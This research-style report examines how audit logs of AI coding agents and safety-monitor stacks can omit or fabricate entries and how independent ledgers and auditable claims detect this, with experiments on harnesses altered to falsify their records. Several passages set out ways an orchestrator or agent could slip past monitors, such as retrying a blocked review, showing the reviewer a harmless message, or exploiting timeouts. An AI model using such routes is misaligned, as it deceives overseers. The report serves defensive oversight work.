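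Claude Sonnet 5 scored the frameworks in three separate passes and had to quote the file and line behind each score. A DeepSeek model repeated the scoring and also found no framework that met the standard. Two people re-judged 33 of the audit's scores and agreed with Claude on 26, but none of those 33 scores were for tamper-evidence. The central finding therefore rests on two models' reading of the code. The audit also left out products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

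### SWE-agent's missing tool calls

Comparing the two records exposed a fault that nobody had planted. In 28 runs, GPT-5.5 sent 412 tool calls to SWE-agent, one of the five harnesses. SWE-agent's saved records lack 37 of those calls, or 9%, and 19 of the 28 records have gaps.

SWE-agent accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several at once, the harness discarded them and prompted it to try again, which explains 21 of the missing calls. Another 14 included a "timeout" argument that SWE-agent doesn't accept, and two remain unexplained. Both kinds of rejection appeared in the model's next prompt, but the record omits the rejected calls and the rejections.

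The gap matters little to a reader who only wants to know what changed in the files, because SWE-agent refused these calls instead of running them. It would matter much more in a safety audit, because it could hide a blocked first attempt, as in Nian and colleagues' example of a misleading log.

The fault also depends on the model. When Claude Sonnet 5 drove SWE-agent, the researchers found misleading gaps or labels in only 4 of 28 records. A company could test its log thoroughly, switch to another model, and end up with an incomplete log even though nobody changed the logging code.

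### Valid hashes on a false record

Dai and colleagues then modified aider, another of the five harnesses, to falsify its own record while it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's first reply, and in 14 others it added a paragraph the model never wrote, claiming that the agent had rerun all the tests and that they had passed.

A hash chain over the harness's record verified in all 28 runs, since every hash matched what the harness had written.

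The researchers gave those 14 records to Claude Sonnet 5 and asked it to explain what had happened in each run. It cited the invented paragraph in all 14 answers, though it correctly labelled it as the agent's own account.

### What readers notice

Harness records are still useful for diagnosis. Three models read the 140 records, along with the failing test's output and the final code changes, and tried to name the fault the agent had been working on. By the majority vote of three grading models, Claude Sonnet 5 was right in 91% of runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 81% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 74%. With only the final code, none of them got above 17%.

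To test whether readers would notice tampering, the researchers made altered copies of 115 records. They deleted an entry in 46, rewrote one in 28 and invented one in 41. They removed clumsy traces, such as duplicated identifiers, by improving the script that made the changes until Claude, shown both copies side by side, picked the altered one only 57.5% of the time. Each reader then judged altered and unaltered copies without seeing the two together. Twenty volunteers did the same, with three verdicts on each copy.

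| Reader | Altered copies flagged (of 115) | Unaltered copies flagged (of 115) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 56 | 6 | 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98 | 48 | 50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 56 | 23 | 33 |
| People, by majority | 42 | 11 | 31 |

Gemini flagged 85% of the altered copies, but it also flagged 42% of the unaltered ones. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, shows why the second figure matters. A small model that saw only a user's request and an agent's final reply seemed to catch four kinds of fault at rates between 34% and 76%. None of those faults changed the reply, so the model couldn't have detected them, and it flagged fault-free runs just as often. Mohammadi therefore subtracts the rate of flags on fault-free runs. By that measure, Gemini and Claude did equally well, and Gemini just flagged more copies of both kinds. Among the readers with few false alarms,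 Claude did best, detecting about half of the alterations. Human volunteers detected 37%, but they were acquaintances of the researchers, not professional auditors.

Deletions were harder to notice than inventions. Claude caught 39% of the deleted entries and 66% of the invented ones, while people caught 35% and 46%. Asking directly whether a record was faithful helped detect inventions but not deletions. For the aider runs, Claude called all 14 records with the invented paragraph unfaithful because they showed no output from the supposed tests. But it objected to records with a missing reply (7 of 14) hardly more often than to honest ones (5 of 13). DeepSeek objected to more of the honest records than of those with a missing reply.

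### How readers overrate their evidence

The models also had to quote passages to support their answers and label each passage as the agent's own words or as corroboration. A program then checked who had written each passage. In one record, for example, a tool reported that a test file was unchanged, and the agent wrote in its next message that all checks had passed. Only the tool's report counts as corroboration.

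Claude labelled 87% of its citations as corroborated, but the program confirmed only 69%, an overstatement of 18 points. DeepSeek overstated by 46 points and Gemini by 55. The program's rules don't seem to have been too strict. Five people applied the same definitions to 100 quotations and agreed with the program on 82. Of the other 18, they couldn't find ten, and they gave seven of the remaining eight less credit than the program had.

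Even the program's figure is generous, because the program accepts tool output that the harness chose to file. Only 16% to 22% of the citations came from material the harness hadn't written, all of it in the two files the researchers supplied (the test output and the final changes). An auditor who uses a model to read logs should therefore use separate software to check who wrote each passage the model relies on.

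### A ledger outside the harness

Dai and colleagues' remedy is a second log, which they call a ledger, written by a process the harness doesn't control. A harness has to call a model and act on its environment, so they record both. A proxy logs every request to the model and every reply, and the sandbox logs every process and file change. The ledger is append-only and hash-chained, and a public authority timestamps its latest entry. Another small process copies the harness's record as the harness writes it, so any later edit shows up directly.

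A program then splits both accounts into units. A unit is one piece of text from the model, one set of arguments for a tool, or one tool output as sent to the model. If *L* is the set of units in the ledger and *R* the set in the harness's record, the comparison asks for two differences:

omissions = *L* \ *R*

fabrications = *R* \ *L*

The first contains everything in the ledger that is missing from the record, and the second contains the reverse. A rewritten message should appear in both, because its original wording is only in the ledger and its new wording is only in the record.

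Each harness stores its record differently, so every format needs a rule of 15 to 26 lines for finding the units, and may also need exemptions. For example, if a run ends just after a tool returns its output, the harness records the output but never sends it to the model, so the output never passes through the proxy. Without an exemption, the program would report a genuine entry as a fabrication. The exemptions depend on the record's structure, never on what a message contains.

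Other projects put their recorders in similar places. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) wraps each tool server in a logging proxy, compares the proxy's log with the agent's, and treats unmatched entries as hidden or fabricated actions. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) combines intercepted shell commands, the agent's own event stream, and hashes of the files before and after a run. *AgentSpy* (2026) works at a lower level and records system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system. If an agent runs a script that reads a private file, the agent's log may contain only the command that started the script, but the system calls include the file read.

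### How well the comparison works

The researchers tested the comparison under increasingly realistic conditions:

| Records | False or altered records reported | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Aider runs falsified while running | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Altered copies from runs used to write the rules | 98 of 115 | Not a fair test, because the program could consult the originals |
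| Altered copies from new runs, each read alone | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 with the exemptions named beforehand, 1 of 115 with all exemptions |
| GPT-5.5 runs on three harnesses, with all rules fixed first | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5 runs on the other two harnesses, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The third row is the hardest to interpret. Of the 115 alterations, the comparison found 43 of 44 omissions, all 28 rewrites and 38 of 43 fabrications. But with only the exemptions the researchers had named in advance, it also flagged 37 honest records, nearly a third. Most of these flags came from final tool outputs, which the researchers had exempted for one harness and later exempted for two more. The figure of 1 in 115 therefore depends partly on exemptions the researchers wrote after reading the records.

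The fourth row avoids this problem because the researchers committed every rule and exemption before the first run. A checker that never flags anything would also have no false alarms, so they also compared honest records with the ledger from a different task's run, and the checker flagged all 199. The zero false alarms came from only 84 records, which is a small sample. If the runs were independent, the true rate could be as high as about 3.5%, which would give a company with 10,000 decisions a day about 350 false alarms daily.

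These counts concern fabrications and rewrites. The search for omissions also flagged 15 of the 84 unaltered records, but SWE-agent had in fact dropped tool calls from all 15. For the last row, the scoring script prepared in advance could find only 3 of 8 omissions in one harness's database. The researchers found all 8 after changing how they decoded the database.

In an adversarial test, a model with access to the rules tried 100 times to add a fabrication that the comparison would miss. The original rules caught 65 of the 100 fabrications. A version repaired after the first 50 attempts caught all of the next 50.

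Running the ledger adds little overhead. The proxy added about a millisecond to each model call, and the ledger took up 2.8 times as much space as the harness's records, mostly because it kept repeated copies of them. Giving the ledger to the model readers was less useful than using a program to compare the logs. With the ledger, the readers named the fault about as often as before, and the share of their citations that pointed to records the harness hadn't written rose by only 5 to 12 percentage points.

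### When the harness also misleads the model

A harness can give the model the same false information that it writes in its record. The proxy will then log the false message accurately, and the two accounts will agree.

Dai and colleagues modified the mini-SWE-agent harness to replace the output of a failing test with a passing result before the model or the record received it. The harness did this in 11 of 14 runs, and in the other three there was no failing result to replace. The environment side of the ledger had recorded each test's exit code, a number the program returns when it finishes, which is nonzero if the test fails. Comparing those codes with the record exposed all 11 runs and raised no alarm on 14 honest ones.

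The agent fixed the fault anyway in 12 runs, so only two records would have misled a reader about the outcome. Claude correctly concluded from the harness's record alone that the faults in those two runs remained. When it also had the ledger, it concluded that the agent had fixed both. Two runs are too few to measure how often this happens, but they show that an independent log can make a reader more confident in a false statement if it records only that somebody made the statement.

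### The operator and the provider's copy

The ledger is an independent record only if the harness can't write to it or reach the model by another route. Nothing enforced this on the early runs. For the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers gave the ledger's two writers separate database accounts and blocked all network access except through the proxy, and no connection to anywhere but the proxy succeeded.

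The design also depends on the operator being honest, since the operator runs the sandbox and could rewrite the ledger. To check the operator, the researchers retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 runs. Every copy matched the ledger byte for byte. This is good evidence that the operator didn't tamper with the record of model calls, but the provider doesn't know which processes ran on the operator's computer, so its copies can't verify that part of the ledger. The copies may also be unavailable. For the two harnesses added later, the provider returned only 426 of 584.

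### PeerReview and accountable virtual machines

The idea of giving each party its own log is older than AI agents. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, developed it for networks of computers whose owners don't trust one another. It works as follows:

1. A computer that sends a message first adds it to its own log. It attaches a signed hash that commits it to everything in that log so far.
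2. The recipient logs the message and returns a signed acknowledgement of its own. Neither side can then deny the exchange.
3. The recipients pass these signed hashes to other computers that act as witnesses. The witnesses use them to check that the sender keeps a single history.
4. The witnesses replay the logged inputs on a correct copy of the sender's software and compare the results with the logged outputs.

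PeerReview calls a computer "exposed" if it sends a message that the correct software would never send, because the log then proves the fault. If a computer fails to answer, the others treat it only as "suspected" until it replies, because the network may just be slow. An auditor should treat a missing log entry with similar care, since a crash or a delay could explain it.

PeerReview can't detect whether a computer reports outside facts truthfully. In the paper's example, a faulty weather station reports a light breeze as a gale, and exposing the error requires data from another station nearby or a satellite image. In the mini-SWE-agent test, the exit code provided this kind of independent check.

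Programmers had to build PeerReview into each application. *Accountable Virtual Machines* (Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues, 2010) removed that requirement by running unmodified software inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that logs all the messages and unpredictable events that affect the software. An auditor can then replay the whole execution. The person being audited runs the recorder, but the auditor doesn't have to trust it, because a falsified log will either contradict the signed hashes or fail to replay. Haeberlen and colleagues tested the method on the online game Counterstrike and detected all 26 cheats they had downloaded from the internet. The frame rate fell by 13%, and each player's log grew by about 148 megabytes an hour.

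Replay works for a game because the recorder captures every source of variation, which it can't do for a rented language model running on someone else's computer. Dai and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing texts instead of replaying the run. An auditor could combine the two methods for a layered safety system, although nobody seems to have tried it. The auditor could treat each monitor's verdict as a recorded input and replay only the orchestrator, which is ordinary code.

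### A second writer between an orchestrator and its monitors

What follows is inference. Dai and colleagues did not test any safety monitors. Their runs used one operator, five coding harnesses, and tasks that lasted at most seven minutes. An orchestrator that handles thousands of emails a day may produce kinds of mismatch that never came up in those runs.

An orchestrator has two similar boundaries. It calls the monitors on one side, and on the other it tells the gateway what to release. In the email example, independent entries could come from the following places:

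| Event | Independent source | What a mismatch could mean |
|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator calls the classifier or the reviewer | A logging proxy, or the vendor's own log | Somebody left out, changed or invented a verdict |
| The recipient rule or the combining rule runs | None, because both run inside the orchestrator. The auditor recomputes the result | The orchestrator ran different code or logged a false result |
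| A person reviews an escalated email | The review tool, if the orchestrator can't write to its log | Somebody invented or altered an approval |
| The gateway sends or refuses the email | The hosting firm's log | An email went out after a block, or without a decision |

Suppose the reviewer blocks the supplier contract, and a badly written orchestrator treats the block as a temporary error and retries. The reviewer's scores vary a little between runs, so a borderline email may pass on the third attempt. If the orchestrator logs only that attempt, its record contains one genuine review that returned allow. A proxy would have recorded all three calls, and the search for omissions would report the two missing blocks. SWE-agent handled its rejected tool calls in much the same way as this orchestrator.

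The second boundary matters if the orchestrator misleads a monitor. It could send the reviewer only the harmless covering note, receive an honest "allow", and then release the email with the contract attached. The proxy's log and the orchestrator's log would both record that verdict, so the auditor would detect the change by comparing a hash of the message the reviewer received with a hash of the message the gateway sent. The reviewer receives the email inside a longer prompt, so the proxy would need a fixed rule for extracting it before hashing.

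Some monitors are hard to record from outside. Anthropic's probe reads activations inside the system that runs Claude, so a proxy in front of the second classifier would record which exchanges the probe escalated but not its scores. Checking a score would require recomputing it with Claude's weights. False alarms are also likely at first. For example, an orchestrator that saves time by reusing an earlier verdict for an identical email would log a verdict with no matching proxy record, and the comparison would need an exemption for it.

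Who runs the proxy probably matters more than exactly where it sits. A proxy on the company's own servers would prove little in a dispute with the supplier. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposed that the user, the agent and each outside service keep separate records, linked by a shared identifier. A service's record would describe the request as it arrived, not as the agent reported it. The proposal was an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, and it expired in November 2026. But the email company could adopt the same arrangement by contract, because the classifier vendor, the AI developer and the hosting firm already handle every message an auditor would want to check.

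A vendor whose classifier missed a leak might prefer to have no record of the call. PeerReview's signed acknowledgements would help, because if the orchestrator signs each request and the vendor signs each verdict, either can later prove what the other sent. The firms' contracts should also set how long each firm keeps its log. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies within 24 hours, while PeerReview's designers recommended keeping entries for months, which is closer to what a dispute over a leaked contract would need.

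## One claim about external emails: what an auditor can conclude

After collecting logs from several writers, an auditor still has to decide what the logs prove, which depends on what the company claimed. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, by Yue Zhao and colleagues, uses an invented teaching example. A firm's agent reads one folder of documents, summarises them and emails them. The firm states that a person approves every external email. An auditor can't check this claim yet, because the firm has not defined approval, said what period the claim covers, or identified any record that could prove it wrong.

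### Rewriting the claim

Zhao and colleagues call a claim auditable if it specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the decision rule. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records. The idea comes from accountancy, where practitioners check that the criteria are suitable and the evidence is available before they accept an engagement. "Our agent is safe" is not auditable, whatever the logs contain, because it does not specify these things. Logging laws don't supply the missing details, since Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires automatic logs but does not specify which records would settle a particular claim.

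The rewritten claim is that in March 2026, every external email the agent sent with an attachment met policy P-7, version 3:

| Element | In the March claim |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | P-7, version 3: a grant must cover each external email with an attachment. The grant must name the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must approve it before the email goes out |
| Actions and period | The agent's external emails during March 2026, but only those with attachments |
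| Records and writers | The agent writes the agent log, the authorisation server writes the grant log, and the mail gateway writes the delivery log |
| Decision rule | Supported, contradicted or undecidable, as defined below |

A grant is a permission issued by the authorisation server, a program separate from the agent. One grant may list several documents for the same recipient, so a person can approve them all at once.

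This claim is much narrower than the firm's original statement. It leaves out emails without attachments, so an agent could paste a confidential document into the body of an email without violating it. A firm that passes the audit should therefore publish only the narrow claim. Settling the wording beforehand also stops the firm from redefining approval after an awkward email turns up.

The decision rule has three possible verdicts. The claim is contradicted if the records establish that an email in scope violated the policy. They can establish that a grant was missing only if the grant log is complete for the relevant period. The claim is supported if the evidence shows that the records captured every email in scope and that each one met the policy. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor has to name the missing record.

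### Five states of the evidence

Zhao and colleagues then vary what the auditor has:

| State | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only the agent's configuration, which lets it email any domain and includes an approval step | March claim undecidable |
| B | Email tx-19: all three logs agree | This email met P-7 |
| C | Email tx-23: a confirmation in the agent's chat window, a delivery, and no grant in a complete grant log | Violation, so the March claim is contradicted |
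| D | Email tx-31: no grant in the agent log, and the grant log for that hour is lost | Undecidable for this email |
| E | A signed agent log with three emails, and a delivery log with four | Undecidable for the fourth email |

The configuration in state A shows what the agent could do in March but not what it did. In state B, the authorisation server logged at 10:02:11 that a user called Alvarez approved a grant for this recipient and attachment. The agent logged the email at 10:02:14, and the gateway logged its delivery one second later with a matching hash. To support the claim about March, an auditor needs these three logs to agree in the same way for every other email in the delivery log.

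State C could look much the same to someone who read only the agent's log. Alvarez's account confirmed the email in the chat window, and the gateway delivered it to a press address. But P-7 requires a grant, and the authorisation server had issued none that covered the email. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft since adopted by an Internet Engineering Task Force working group, also states that a confirmation in an agent's own interface is not authorisation by itself, and that the agent must tie it to a grant from the authorisation server. The finding does not show that Alvarez objected to the email, which Alvarez may well have wanted to send.

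The verdict in state C depends on the grant log having no gaps. Because P-7 allows approval in advance, a grant may be hours or days old when the agent uses it. If the server had lost an hour of its log from the day before tx-23, that hour could have contained the grant, and tx-23 would be undecidable too. The server lost the relevant hour for tx-31 during a storage migration. An auditor who reported a violation for tx-31 would be treating the gap in the log as proof that the email had no grant. Zhao and colleagues would report the lost log separately, as a record-keeping failure.

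The fourth email in state E is in doubt for a different reason. The grant log contains no matching grant, but nobody knows whether the agent sent the email. The agent may have bypassed its log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. If the gateway had recorded which program connected to it, that field might have established a violation.

### Why identical records lead to the same verdict

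Zhao and colleagues use a simple model to prove when a verdict is possible. The audited party, which is the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records. It may leave out an email, but it never logs one it did not send. Independent writers, such as the gateway and the authorisation server, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party can't alter those records. A decision rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false.

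Now take two possible histories of March. In one, the agent sends emails *a* and *b*, both with valid grants. In the other, it also sends *c* without a grant and leaves *c* out of its log. An auditor who has only the agent's log sees *a* and *b* in both cases:

records(history 1) = records(history 2), so verdict(history 1) = verdict(history 2)

"Supported" would be wrong for the history that includes *c*, and "contradicted" would be wrong for the one that doesn't, so a sound rule must return "undecidable". This is the paper's central lemma. It applies to any rule, so a more experienced auditor or a stronger AI model would not help if the log stayed the same.

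The lemma assumes that the auditor wants certainty. Financial auditors often test a sample and accept a small risk of error, but Zhao and colleagues leave sampling aside. Sampling from the agent's log would not solve this problem anyway, because the log doesn't contain *c*.

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) gives a similar criterion for questions of legal fact: a question can be answered from a record only if the record's contents determine the answer. For example, a log may show that an agent sent a file but not whether the file contained protected data, and more entries of the same kind would not settle that question.

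### Three conditions for support

The lemma leads to three conditions that the evidence must meet before an auditor can return "supported". The method is to start with a history in which the claim is true and look for a change that makes it false without changing the records.

An auditor who reads only the agent's log can't rule out an external email that was sent without a grant and never logged. Supporting the claim therefore requires coverage, meaning evidence that rules out an unrecorded violation. A gateway log can provide that evidence if every external email has to pass through the gateway.

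Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, proposes a simple measure of coverage:

*C* = *M* / *N*(expected)

Here *N*(expected) is the number of events that should have a record, and *M* is the number that do. Suppose all four emails in state E came from the agent. The agent's log has a coverage of 3/4 measured against the gateway's count, but 3/3 measured against its own, because its own count also omits the missing email. The expected number therefore has to come from a source other than the log being checked. Brömme warns that even then, full coverage does not rule out events outside the system, such as an email sent by another route.

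The second condition is that an independent record must tie the approval to the details that determine the action's effect, which in P-7 are the recipient and the attachment. If only the agent's interface recorded that Alvarez approved an email, the records could be the same even if Alvarez had approved nothing. If the authorisation server recorded an approval but not the recipient, an auditor could not tell from its entry whether the approved email was addressed to the firm's lawyers or to the press.

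A log can meet published guidance and still fail this condition. The minimum audit fields proposed by Kasselman and colleagues include the action requested and the authorisation decision, but not the action's arguments, such as an email's recipient. *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026) proposes a companion format that could fill this gap. One signed record commits to the exact bytes of the approved request, and a paired record commits to the hash recorded for the request that the system sent. Neither record would show what the approver understood. Requiring a separate approval for every email might even reduce that understanding, since people who approve hundreds of requests tend to stop reading them.

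The third condition is that the auditor tests completeness separately from integrity. Signatures and checkpoints still verify after an omission, so the auditor can't use them to tell the two histories apart. In tests by Dai and colleagues, the hash chain likewise verified on all 28 falsified runs. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) gives similar limits for other evidence: a sender's signature supports authorship but not delivery, and even a signed receipt does not establish delivery.

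An engineer can test whether a log is complete by causing failures on purpose. *Mandato* (2026), a design for controlling agents' actions, includes a plan to restart its proxy and interrupt its decision service, then count how many of the calls that reached their destination also appear in the log. The target is 100%, and any missing call counts as a defect.

### Why one exception is enough

Suppose the delivery log for March contains 400 emails from the agent, and the auditor has matched 399 of them to valid grants. If the remaining email is tx-23, the records contradict the claim. The email appears in both the gateway's log and the agent's own, so it exists in every history that fits the records. The grant log is complete and contains no grant for tx-23, so no such grant exists in any of those histories. More records about the other 399 emails could not change this conclusion.

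If the last one is tx-31 instead, the claim is undecidable despite the 399 matches. The claim is supported only if no history consistent with the records contains a violation, and here one does. An auditor may therefore never reach a verdict of "supported" for a claim about every email at a large firm that loses an hour of logs every few months. Meeting the three conditions is necessary but not sufficient. Zhao and colleagues have not tested the method on a real system, so nobody knows how often auditors using it would reach a verdict.

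### When an independent writer is wrong

All these results depend on independent writers being accurate. Otherwise, the lemma applies to their records too. If the authorisation server can lose a grant without leaving a visible gap, the records for tx-23 are consistent with either a violation or a properly approved email. If the server can record grants that were never made, no number of matches can support the claim.

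The assumption can fail even if everyone is honest. P-7 requires approval before sending, and for tx-19 the two logged times are only four seconds apart. If the authorisation server's clock were five seconds slow, Alvarez would have approved the email one second after the gateway delivered it. Zhao and colleagues recommend, as a next step, that the gateway check the grant before it sends the email. An auditor could then establish the order without comparing two clocks.

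The model also assumes that an approval from a signed-in account came from the account's owner. This is questionable when an AI agent controls the user's browser, because the agent might be able to approve its own request. Kasselman and colleagues recommend that users sign in with something like a passkey. That would help most if the server required it again for each approval, since the agent might otherwise be able to use a session that is already open.

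Deliberate falsification is harder to rule out. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) cites a survey of 100 practitioners, some of whom described colleagues falsifying records. The survey shows that this happens, but not how often it affects logs written by software. In the March case, the agent's team, the identity team and the IT department all work for the same firm, so one executive could pressure all three. Records written by a gateway that another company runs, as in the purchasing example, would be more independent.

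An auditor can limit the damage by noting which writers each finding depends on. The finding that the agent sent tx-23 depends on two writers, one of which had a reason to hide the email. The finding that nobody granted permission depends only on the authorisation server, so the auditor should look for a second source for that finding, such as a backup or the notices the server sent to users.

### What the record of one action needs

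The March claim covers many emails, and the auditor has to judge each of them separately. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues list five dimensions that determine whether a record allows this. The right-hand column applies them to the March case:

| Dimension | Question for the auditor | Weakness in the March case |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The agent's log may be missing the fourth email |
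| Lifecycle coverage | In what context, including retries and approvals? | tx-23 has a confirmation but no grant |
| Policy checkability | Can the record settle whether the action complied? | The grant record for tx-31 is lost |
| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible? | A person may have used the agent's account |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | No outside party holds a checkpoint of the agent's log |

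A log can fail on any one dimension and still pass on the others. Nian and colleagues also measure separately whether an action appears in the log and how many of the necessary fields its entry contains. A log that includes every email but omits every recipient would score perfectly on the first measure and poorly on the second.

Their result that one missing field can make a policy uncheckable follows directly from their definition, under which a policy is decidable only if the record contains every field it requires. The lemma shows why the definition is reasonable, since an entry without the recipient could describe an email to an approved address or one to a stranger. The lemma also suggests an exception when no possible value of the missing field would change the answer. For example, if a complete grant log contains no grants, an external email with an attachment violates P-7 whoever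 received it.

Recording these fields doesn't have to slow an agent down much. The median delay of 8.3 milliseconds mentioned earlier comes from Aegis, a tool made by members of the same group. Aegis scans the arguments of each tool call and applies the policy to the call. Across 1,000 calls, 95% of the delays were below 14.7 milliseconds and 99% were below 23.1. Aegis also stopped all 48 prepared attacks and raised false alarms on 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. But its records usually identified only the component that acted, not the whole chain of agents and people behind the request.

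A check that runs a language model takes much longer than writing a log entry. *Governed MCP* (2026) reports that its model-based check took about 358 milliseconds, while the parts of its gateway that did not use a model took 11.3 microseconds in total, including less than one microsecond to add an entry to the log. Most of the delay in a layered safety system therefore probably comes from the monitors, and leaving fields out of the log would save almost no time.

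### A claim about a monitor

Zhao and colleagues do not apply their method to safety monitors, so this example is the report's own. The company with the purchasing agent claims that "monitor M checked every external email before it was sent". M is the language-model reviewer that the company rents from an AI developer.

"Checked" could mean that M received the email, that it finished reading it, or that its verdict arrived in time to matter. The company therefore writes a policy: before the mail gateway releases an external email, it must have received a completed verdict from M on that exact message, including attachments. The AI developer must have signed the verdict, and M must be the version named in the policy. The claim covers every external email that the purchasing agent sent in November 2026. It needs these records:

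| Record | Writer | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Every email released, with its hash, the sending program, and the signed verdict received beforehand | Hosting firm (mail gateway) | Which emails need a verdict, and whether each had one in time |
| Every review, with the message hash, M's version, start, end and verdict | AI developer | Whether M finished, and on which message |
| Network rules and traffic records showing that the agent can send mail only through the gateway | Network provider | That no email took another route |
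| Requests to M, time-outs and retries | Company (orchestrator) | Why a verdict was missing |

An auditor can use the orchestrator's log to explain a failure, but the company can't use it to prove its claim. The claim is supported if the gateway was the only route for external emails and every email it released had a valid verdict, but even one email released without a verdict contradicts the claim.

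Suppose the gateway released 1,199 emails with valid verdicts in November, and M timed out on one more. The verdict on the claim depends on what the gateway did next:

| After the time-out | Finding for this email | November claim |
|---|---|---|
| The gateway never sent it | Outside the claim, which covers only sent emails | Supported |
| M finished on a second attempt, and the gateway then sent it | Met the policy | Supported |
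| The gateway sent it without a verdict | Violated the policy | Contradicted |
| The gateway sent it, but its record of the verdict is lost | Undecidable, unless the AI developer's log settles it | Undecidable, or contradicted |

In the last case, a complete log from the AI developer could show that M had not finished when the gateway released the email. That would contradict the claim, because the gateway could not yet have received M's verdict. If the log shows that M finished a second before the release, the email is still undecidable, because the verdict may have reached the gateway too late.

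Ordinary mail software already offers this choice. According to Postfix's *MILTER README*, when an external mail filter fails, the mail server by default returns a temporary error so that the sender will try again. An administrator can instead choose "accept", which lets mail through as if the filter did not exist. Viktor Dukhovni explained in a mailing-list message quoted by Tom (2019) that a time-out counts as such a failure. With "accept", one review that timed out would make the company's claim false even though every component had worked as configured.

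The company could make a weaker claim, such as that M checked at least 99.9% of external emails. If the gateway released all 1,200 and 1,199 had verdicts, the rate is 99.92%, which supports the claim. The auditor still needs the gateway's full count to calculate the rate. But time-outs may not be random, because M takes longer to read a long attachment. If the gateway releases emails after a time-out, an agent could get a confidential contract past M by attaching it to a very large file, and the company's rate would hardly change.

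## Article 12 of the EU AI Act and the draft logging standards

The firms in the last section chose which claims to make and which records to keep. The EU AI Act takes away some of that choice for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, and AI in certain products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. Checks on a purchasing agent's emails would probably fall outside both groups. But a similar stack would almost certainly be high-risk if an employer used it to screen job applications and any layer could reject an applicant. In such a stack, a fixed rule might look for a required licence, a classifier might score the CV, and a language-model reviewer might read the cover letter.

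### What Article 12 requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify when a system may present a risk or has changed substantially. They must also support monitoring by the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) and the deployer (the organisation that uses it). For most systems, the article doesn't list what a log entry must contain.

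The exception is remote biometric identification, which typically means identifying people at a distance by comparing their faces with a database. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary from a German engineering association, gives the minimum contents of these logs:

- the start and end of each use
- the reference database
- the input data that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

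This is a small layered system. Under Article 14(5), a deployer generally can't act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it, so the combining rule is that both must agree. The list requires the log to identify who checked the match, but not to record what each person decided. If the police don't act on a match, the minimum log can't show whether one reviewer rejected it, both did, or neither looked at it. The log also keeps input data only for matches, which limits how many bystanders' faces the police store but leaves no way to study the people the system missed.

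None of this applies yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and was to take effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives the new application dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The original dates were in August 2026 and August 2027.

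Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. If the employer rents its reviewer from an AI developer, the developer's log of each review is outside the employer's control, and the developer may be neither the provider nor the deployer of the hiring system. The most useful independent record might then have no legal retention period, and the employer would have to secure one by contract.

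### What the article leaves open

Article 12 does not mention tamper evidence, an independent writer, or a record of how several checks combined. Its wording does not clearly forbid an employer from keeping the log in a text file that its own administrators can edit, with the orchestrator writing every entry and recording only one final result per applicant.

A regulator could still object that a log doesn't help anyone identify a risk if it doesn't show that a monitor failed. This is a good argument for recording each monitor's status and verdict, but a weaker one for tamper evidence, because Article 12 is concerned with product safety, where a provider reads its own logs to find faults. Tamper evidence matters most when the provider is a party to a dispute, which Article 12 doesn't address.

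### Explanations under Article 86

Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions the right to a clear and meaningful explanation from the deployer of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the deployer bases the decision on the output of an Annex III system (other than one for critical infrastructure), the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person considers that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

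Article 86 doesn't mention logs, so the employer might have a language model write the explanation from the application and the outcome. The letter would be clear, but the applicant couldn't tell whether it was true. The employer could argue that Article 86 requires only the main elements of a decision, not its full causal history, and that a readable approximation is more useful than a table of scores. That argument has some force for the reviewer's verdict, which nobody can fully explain, but much less for the system's role. Suppose the letter states that a recruiter considered the application, but the recruiter opened the file only after the system had sent the rejection. The letter would be false about the system's role, which Article 86 covers, and the applicant would need a time-stamped record to prove it.

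A generated explanation without a faithful record could therefore pass unnoticed, but the employer could hardly know that it had met its duty. The employer would be safer computing the list of failed checks from the record, having the model put the list into plain language, and using software to confirm that the letter still names every check. To explain the reviewer's verdict, the employer could report what happened when it reran the review with altered applications, or admit that it knows only the verdict. If the missing licence and the cover letter were each enough for a rejection, an explanation that mentions only the licence would be true but would not help the applicant, as in Arunkumar's housing case. Article 86 does not specify whether the second reason is a "main element".

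### ISO/IEC 24970 and prEN 18229-1

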